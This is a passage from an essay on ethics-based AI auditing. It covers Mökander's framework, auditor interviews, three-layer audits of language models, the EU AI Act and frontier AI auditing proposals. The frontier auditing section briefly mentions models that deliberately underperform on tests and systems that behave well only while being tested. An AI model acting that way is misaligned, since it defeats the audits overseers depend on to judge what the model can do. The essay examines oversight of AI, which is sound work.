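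The auditors said companies came to them mainly because they expected regulation, especially the European Union's AI Act, or feared for their reputations. Few clients were ready, and one auditor described clients as "nowhere near ready to perform audits." Some could not say where their data had come from or who had made important design choices.

Auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, which are easier to turn into technical tests than principles such as human autonomy. Many audits examined only a model's outputs, while AstraZeneca's auditors examined the organisation but not the models. Both approaches fall short of the holistic criterion, and a few of the organisations in the interviews tried to avoid this by offering both.

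The auditors mostly spoke to data scientists, engineers, lawyers and managers. They sought out members of the public in only a few cases, although audits should include diverse stakeholders according to the 2021 paper. In the loan example, such an auditor would meet the people who built the score but probably not the nurse who was refused a loan.

Few of the auditors had a clear idea of what a successful audit would be, and some were intrigued by the question because it was new to them. Others named a finished report, better accuracy, a smaller gap between groups, or a client that acted on their advice. One described removing 20 inputs from a client's model and adjusting its settings, which greatly reduced its disparate impact (the difference in outcomes between groups). This is the sort of re-design that Mökander and colleagues hoped for, although the only evidence for it is the auditor's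 own account. Checking an audit's effects later was often difficult. Another auditor said that several systems had gone out of use after the audit, and that the metrics had changed so quickly that last year's were no longer adequate.

Nearly every audit produced a technical report, but almost all the reports stayed inside the client company. For the most part, auditors only imagined that clients might publish them later. A report that nobody outside the company sees can do little to build the public trust that Mökander and colleagues hope audits will create.

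The interviews also show how easily collaboration weakens independence. Outside auditors often worked as consultants too and hoped for further contracts. Several had to build their own models to improve a client's results. Many told the researchers that their work might not count as "true" auditing. Schiff and colleagues see this as a stage in the growth of a young profession and think it is too early to call it a failure. That was a fair judgment in 2022, when auditors had few settled rules to work with. However, their sample came almost entirely from the private sector, and auditors may well describe their own work generously.

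### Do the audits come too late?

Some critics think the usual methods would miss important things even if auditors applied them well. *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, by Yung-Hsuan Wu (2024), argues that ethics-based auditing is "top-down and post-hoc" because auditors start with abstract principles, look for signs of them, and arrive after developers have made the decisions that matter. *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* (2022) had already raised the problem of timing, which is worst when an audit uncovers a fault in the earliest design choices.

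Wu spent October to December 2023 observing an AI lab in Belgrade, where Wu was a paid intern. The lab, part of a non-governmental organisation that trains diplomats, was building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences. Before the lab could automate summaries, someone had to decide what a good summary was. A linguist taught the developers to see a discussion as questions and answers. A debater taught them to look for arguments and supporting facts. The organisation's chief conference reporter wanted to know only what speakers had said that was new. Wu drew flowcharts of a typical panel discussion and wrote a script telling a model to follow them.

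Each of these choices affected whose words the system would treat as important, and an auditor reading the finished documentation might find no mention of the alternatives. The lab's manager also worried that its chatbot could mistake a politician's personal opinion for a country's official position. He regarded this as a performance problem, but it was also an ethical one because it could mislead users about what a government had said.

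Wu proposes "ethnographic audit trails" to catch such decisions. A social scientist or ethicist would work inside the lab and keep a dated record of what developers decided, who influenced them and what they rejected. Software already logs changes to code, but usually not the arguments behind them. Wu presents the trails as a supplement to existing audits and admits that they would be expensive and are untested. They would also make the independence problem worse, because Wu found that the lab gave more access to observers who were more useful to it. The best-informed auditor would therefore be the one who had helped to build the system.

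Wu's objection about timing applies more to how companies have audited than to the 2021 paper, which proposes auditing throughout a system's development and use. AstraZeneca's example also weakens the charge that audits are top-down. The company consulted its employees widely before settling its principles, and its auditors asked open questions that left room for concerns the principles did not mention.

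But auditing more often does not help an auditor know what to look for. Someone who checks every month for unequal refusal rates may still never ask why the lender decided to predict profit. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) makes a related criticism, that auditors have little guidance on what it means to "identify" a principle in an algorithmic system. Continuous auditing would also take a lot of staff time. If AstraZeneca had repeated its audit every quarter with the same effort, its staff would have spent 8,000 hours a year on it without testing a model.

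### Did anything change afterwards?

Audits of some kind are now fairly common among large companies with developed ethics programmes. Of the companies in Ethisphere's 2026 group, 42% had run a separate audit of responsible AI use in the previous two years. Researchers are still designing new methods. *Impact Matters!* (2026), for example, sets out an audit built on at least four interviews covering 68 topics and 218 questions.

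No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what ethics-based audits change in the systems or organisations that undergo them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) comes closer than most, with interviews about how practitioners interpret and act on audit records. It involved four people, all working in e-commerce, and studied an auditing tool rather than systems before and after an audit.

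The best-known improvements followed a different kind of audit, in which outsiders tested a product and published what they found. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of Twitter, whose users noticed in 2020 that its image-cropping software often favoured white faces over Black ones. The company then released the code and offered prizes to people who found further bias. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested facial analysis systems on a diverse set of faces and found large differences in accuracy, which led to fairer systems. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audit research, reports that an audit led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train and test image software. The review also found that the effects of audits are often unclear at first and emerge slowly.

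These cases do not prove that public testing works better than a private ethics-based audit. Most company audits are internal, so the public may never hear about a successful one, while people remember the outside tests that had results. To find out which works better, researchers would need to compare systems before and after an audit, preferably alongside similar unaudited systems. A lender could make this possible by publishing its refusal rates for both periods, but few of the companies in Schiff and colleagues' interviews had released even a summary of their audits.

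## How has later work on AI auditing used or changed the idea?

Mökander did much of the later work on ethics-based auditing, with various co-authors. He began with a sequel subtitled *Intervention Points and Policy Implications*, in which Mökander and Axente (2021) asked when an auditor can still affect how an organisation builds and uses a system. They list eleven points: the statement of values, the code of conduct, the ethics board, consultation with the people affected, staff training, performance criteria and rewards, channels for reporting problems, product development, deployment and redesign, periodic audits, and the monitoring of outputs.

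Many organisations already have most of these, so the auditor mainly checks whether they work and whether they agree with one another. Suppose the lender in the earlier example pays its developers a bonus when income from interest and fees goes up. They may well then build a model that predicts profit instead of repayment. An auditor who compared the bonus scheme with the lender's promise of equal treatment could spot the conflict before anyone wrote any code. This partly answers the complaint that audits come too late, although Mökander and Axente do not offer a procedure for making such comparisons.

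They also tied auditing more closely to management. An audit might help regulators enforce the law, help companies control risks to their reputation, or inform customers, investors or campaigners, and they focused on helping companies. Yet they argue that people subject to automated decisions should be able to hold those decisions to account, much as citizens do with political power. An audit that a company runs to protect its reputation may do very little for these people. The article's policy proposals, which include standard reporting formats and an independent body to oversee the audits, would help them more.

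### What the fieldwork changed

Mökander's doctoral thesis (2023) includes the 2021 paper as its third chapter and the AstraZeneca study as its fourth. By the end, the original 16 constraints have become 18. Mökander dropped the conflict between ethical demands and incentives to innovate, and added three others: the cost of audits, the difficulty of deciding which systems an audit should cover, and employees' lack of interest in taking part. All three had come up at AstraZeneca, where developers were keener to build new systems than to document old ones or meet auditors. (The thesis also counts the outside auditors' time within the audit's 2,000 hours, which the earlier account gave as employees' time alone.)

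Mökander and his colleagues based the seven criteria in the 2021 paper on the literature alone. After the fieldwork, Mökander settled on five conditions for a workable audit: a regular and transparent procedure, clarity about scope and baseline, continuous monitoring, a combination of organisational and technical methods, and an independent auditor. The audit in his own case study did not fully meet the first condition, because the firm that audited AstraZeneca treated its procedure as a trade secret and never published it. He recommends that anyone who claims to have had a system audited disclose the procedure and discuss how much confidence the result deserves.

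The thesis also makes more modest claims about what audits achieve. Mökander criticises researchers and policymakers who write that audits "ensure" ethical systems. He thinks a more realistic aim is to expose hidden choices and reach decisions that an organisation can defend in public. But he assumes throughout that the organisation has already committed to a coherent set of principles, so the thesis brings the problem of ethics shopping no closer to a solution.

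### Three layers for language models

The 2021 scheme works best for a system with one job, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have many. One company trains the model and many others build products on it, so an auditor cannot simply ask what the model is for or measure its effects in one setting. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, proposed dividing the work into three kinds of audit.

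| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer's procedures, incentives, risk management and records of how it trained the model | Documents, staff, facilities and training data | The developer's management and directors, with selected evidence for regulators and companies building products |
| Model audit, after initial training and before release | The model's performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, and its training data | The model's internal settings and training data | The developer, and companies building products |
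| Application audit, before and after launch | Whether a product's purpose is legal and ethical and suits the model, and how the product affects people | Usually only the product's outputs and public documents | The public, at least in summary |

If the lender replaced its scoring system with an assistant that read applications and recommended decisions, and the assistant was built on another company's language model, the governance audit would check whether the model's developer had defined permitted uses and made someone responsible for failures. The model audit would test how the model handles unusual inputs, whether it leaks personal data from its training material, and how often it produces falsehoods. One test the authors suggest, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions on 38 subjects, but they warn that a high score would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field such as lending.

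An auditor would compare refusal rates between postcode districts during the application audit. Mökander and colleagues leave checks for discrimination mainly to this layer because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country. They also want the results of each audit to inform the others. If the model audit shows that the model misreads foreign employment records, the lender's auditor should check that the lender has allowed for this. Records of nurses wrongly refused loans should then go back to the developer, and the next governance audit should check whether the developer used them.

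The 2023 proposal deals with several weaknesses of the 2021 scheme. It specifies what access each audit needs, whereas the earlier paper listed poor access as a constraint. The 2021 scheme allowed a specially designated department to carry out the audit, but the 2023 proposal requires outside auditors at every layer, because competition gives developers a reason to ignore their own staff's warnings. It also combines a review of the organisation with tests of the technology, which AstraZeneca's process audit did not.

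The authors still want auditors and developers to collaborate, and accept that this raises reasonable doubts about the auditors' independence. They describe five possible kinds of auditor, from private firms to an international agency, without choosing one. They also don't explain how to make a company act on the findings. Their proposal draws on 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, but they did not test it on a model.

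Their definition of auditing changed as well. The 2021 paper defined it as assessing behaviour for consistency with principles or norms. The 2023 paper cites the earlier one, but defines auditing as an independent process of gathering evidence about "an entity's actions or properties" and reporting it to those concerned. Adding "properties" allows an auditor to examine what a model could do as well as what it has done. The definition no longer mentions principles, and ethics is now one of three standards, alongside legality and technical robustness. The article's title also omits "ethics-based", although Mökander restored the term when he made the article a chapter of his thesis.

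### Who else used it?

The most substantial use of the idea by other researchers is *Ethics-based AI auditing*, by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024). They adopt the 2021 definition and review how research on auditing treats ethical principles. They contrast the definition with one by Brown and colleagues, who start from a system's negative effects on people's rights and interests. An auditor following Brown would begin with the nurse the lender refused, while one following the 2021 paper would begin with the lender's published principles. Brown's approach makes it harder for a lender to pass an audit by setting itself an easy limit.

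Laine and colleagues began with 3,331 search results and ended with 140 studies published before March 2022, of which they classed 93 as ethics-based. A study counted as ethics-based if it gave sustained attention to at least one principle or requirement from the European Commission's expert group, even if it did not use the term "ethics-based auditing". The 93 include Sandvig's 2014 proposal, the 2018 tests of facial analysis software, and three studies that Mökander co-wrote. The review therefore shows that many researchers audited systems for ethical problems, but not that all 93 studies followed Mökander's approach.

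The researchers sorted the studies by principle. Justice and fairness appeared in 83 studies, transparency in 54, avoiding harm in 41, responsibility in 39, privacy in 25, trust in 22, doing good in 20, and freedom and autonomy in 13. The first four figures differ by one elsewhere in the review. The researchers report that none of the studies mentioned sustainability, dignity or solidarity. This cannot be quite right, because their sample contains the 2021 paper, which lists challenges to human dignity among its constraints and includes the environment in its impact assessment. But the imbalance is clearly real. Bias gets more attention partly because researchers can measure it and write software to reduce it.

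They also grouped the definitions of fairness, bias, transparency and accountability into 31 types. Twenty-two were mainly about how people design and run systems, and only nine were about results. Just two were both technical and about results, including the statistical measures that an auditor would need to compare refusal rates. The studies offered many tools to developers but did not address managers or investors, even though managers usually have to pay for an audit and act on it.

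Some later researchers have tried to repair the idea. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), for example, keeps ethics-based auditing but proposes that auditors of medical AI ask what a tool enables people to do and be, which would give vague principles more content. This is a more meaningful influence than being cited in a list of auditing methods, as the 2021 paper is in a footnote of the 2023 paper on language models.

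### Audits against law and standards

The 2021 paper left legal compliance out of its scope, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes it central. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so a company that provides a credit-scoring system must carry out its own conformity assessment, which checks the system against legal requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Outside organisations, called notified bodies, mainly assess certain biometric systems and products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices. A credit-scoring system could therefore satisfy the procedure without an independent auditor seeing it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

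In 2023, Mökander and colleagues complained that the draft EU AI Act contained nothing like their governance and model audits. The final Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. That fills part of the gap, but the timing does not show that the paper influenced the Act.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not any particular model, so the work is fairly similar to AstraZeneca's process audit. But the general rules for such certifiers forbid them to consult on the management systems they certify, while the auditor in the 2021 paper both judges and advises.

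The UK government has concentrated on the quality of auditors. In its September 2025 roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, it planned to bring together interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics for the profession, a description of the skills auditors need, and guidance on the information they should receive. The plan could make auditors more competent, but it does not require the lender to hire one.

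### Checking the leading developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of companies that develop AI systems no more than a year behind the most capable. Auditors would verify these companies' safety and security claims and compare their conduct with relevant standards, using information the public cannot see. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

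Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report that supplied the 2021 paper's definition, and several others, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, worked on both reports. The resemblance between frontier auditing and ethics-based auditing may therefore come more from the 2020 report than from the 2021 paper.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who tests only the best-known product may miss a riskier model that staff use internally. AstraZeneca's auditors faced a similar problem when they had to rely on the business to suggest projects. Even a thorough test can soon go out of date if a company gives its model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

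| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside, and a little internal information | The auditor still takes much of the company's word on trust |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some access to the models' inner workings, with internal records and staff interviews | The auditor can find errors but may miss deliberate deception |
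| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to investigate any concern | The auditor also looks for deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | The auditor can rule out serious deception |

At the second level, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests, look for models that deliberately underperform, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. This last check would make it harder for a company to do what Volkswagen did and have its product behave well only during the test. In January 2026, the authors considered the first level achievable, expected the second to be achievable by mid-year, and thought the top two were not yet feasible. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach the second soon.

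The proposal covers auditor independence in more detail than the 2021 paper. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit if such audits became common.

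### The three approaches compared

| | Ethics-based auditing (2021) | Law and formal standards | Frontier AI auditing (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the baseline? | The organisation may write its own principles or adopt someone else's | Legislators and standards bodies | Companies through their own policies, together with regulators and industry practice |
| What does the auditor examine? | People, procedures, code and effects | Under the AI Act, a high-risk system and how its provider manages quality; under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation's management of AI | The developer as a whole, including unreleased systems |
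| What access is there? | Whatever the organisation agrees to give | The provider checks itself, or a notified body receives documents and, where necessary, data and models | Non-public information, in amounts that rise with the assurance level |
| Who sees the result? | The organisation, which publishes its principles but can keep other parts private | Authorities can demand the documents, and the public can see a summary entry for most high-risk systems | Directors and executives see the full report, regulators sometimes do, and the public may get a summary |
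| What follows a failure? | The authors want sanctions and loss of licences, but a voluntary audit provides neither | The provider must correct or withdraw the system and may face a fine; a certifier can withhold a certificate | The company can fix problems before publication; buyers and insurers may add pressure |

The law is strongest on what happens after a failure, while frontier auditing is strongest on auditors' access. Frontier auditing only partly stops companies from choosing their own baseline. Auditors would judge a developer partly by its own safety policy, so a company that promises little would have fewer commitments to meet. Outside standards and the auditor's freedom to choose the tests would limit this advantage. The proposal also wouldn't directly help the refused nurse, because it covers companies that develop frontier models, not lenders that only use them.

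### Why go beyond the law?

Even if legal audits have the strongest penalties, one reason to keep a separate ethical baseline is that the law does not regulate many systems and decisions, such as the steering of anxious customers towards expensive loans. Mökander and Axente argue that automated decisions can deserve scrutiny even when they are legal, and point out that the draft AI Act encouraged voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk category. The final Act does too.

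Voluntary audits can also make later legislation easier. Brundage and colleagues expect early habits of access and disclosure to influence what regulators can later demand. A government may find it simpler to require an audit that some companies have already undergone than an untried one.

Critics such as Luke Munn, whom Mökander discusses in his thesis, think that companies adopt voluntary measures to avoid or delay regulation. Mökander replies that ethics-based audits are compatible with the AI Act and can complement it. A company can indeed conduct these audits and comply with the Act, but it could still use the audits to lobby against regulation, which Floridi had warned about.

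The case for an ethical baseline is much stronger when the law already sets a minimum and the company does not choose the standards above it alone. For example, borrowers' groups could help decide how large a gap in refusal rates a lender may tolerate. The lender could still promise more than the law requires, but it would find it harder to choose a limit just because its own figures already met it.
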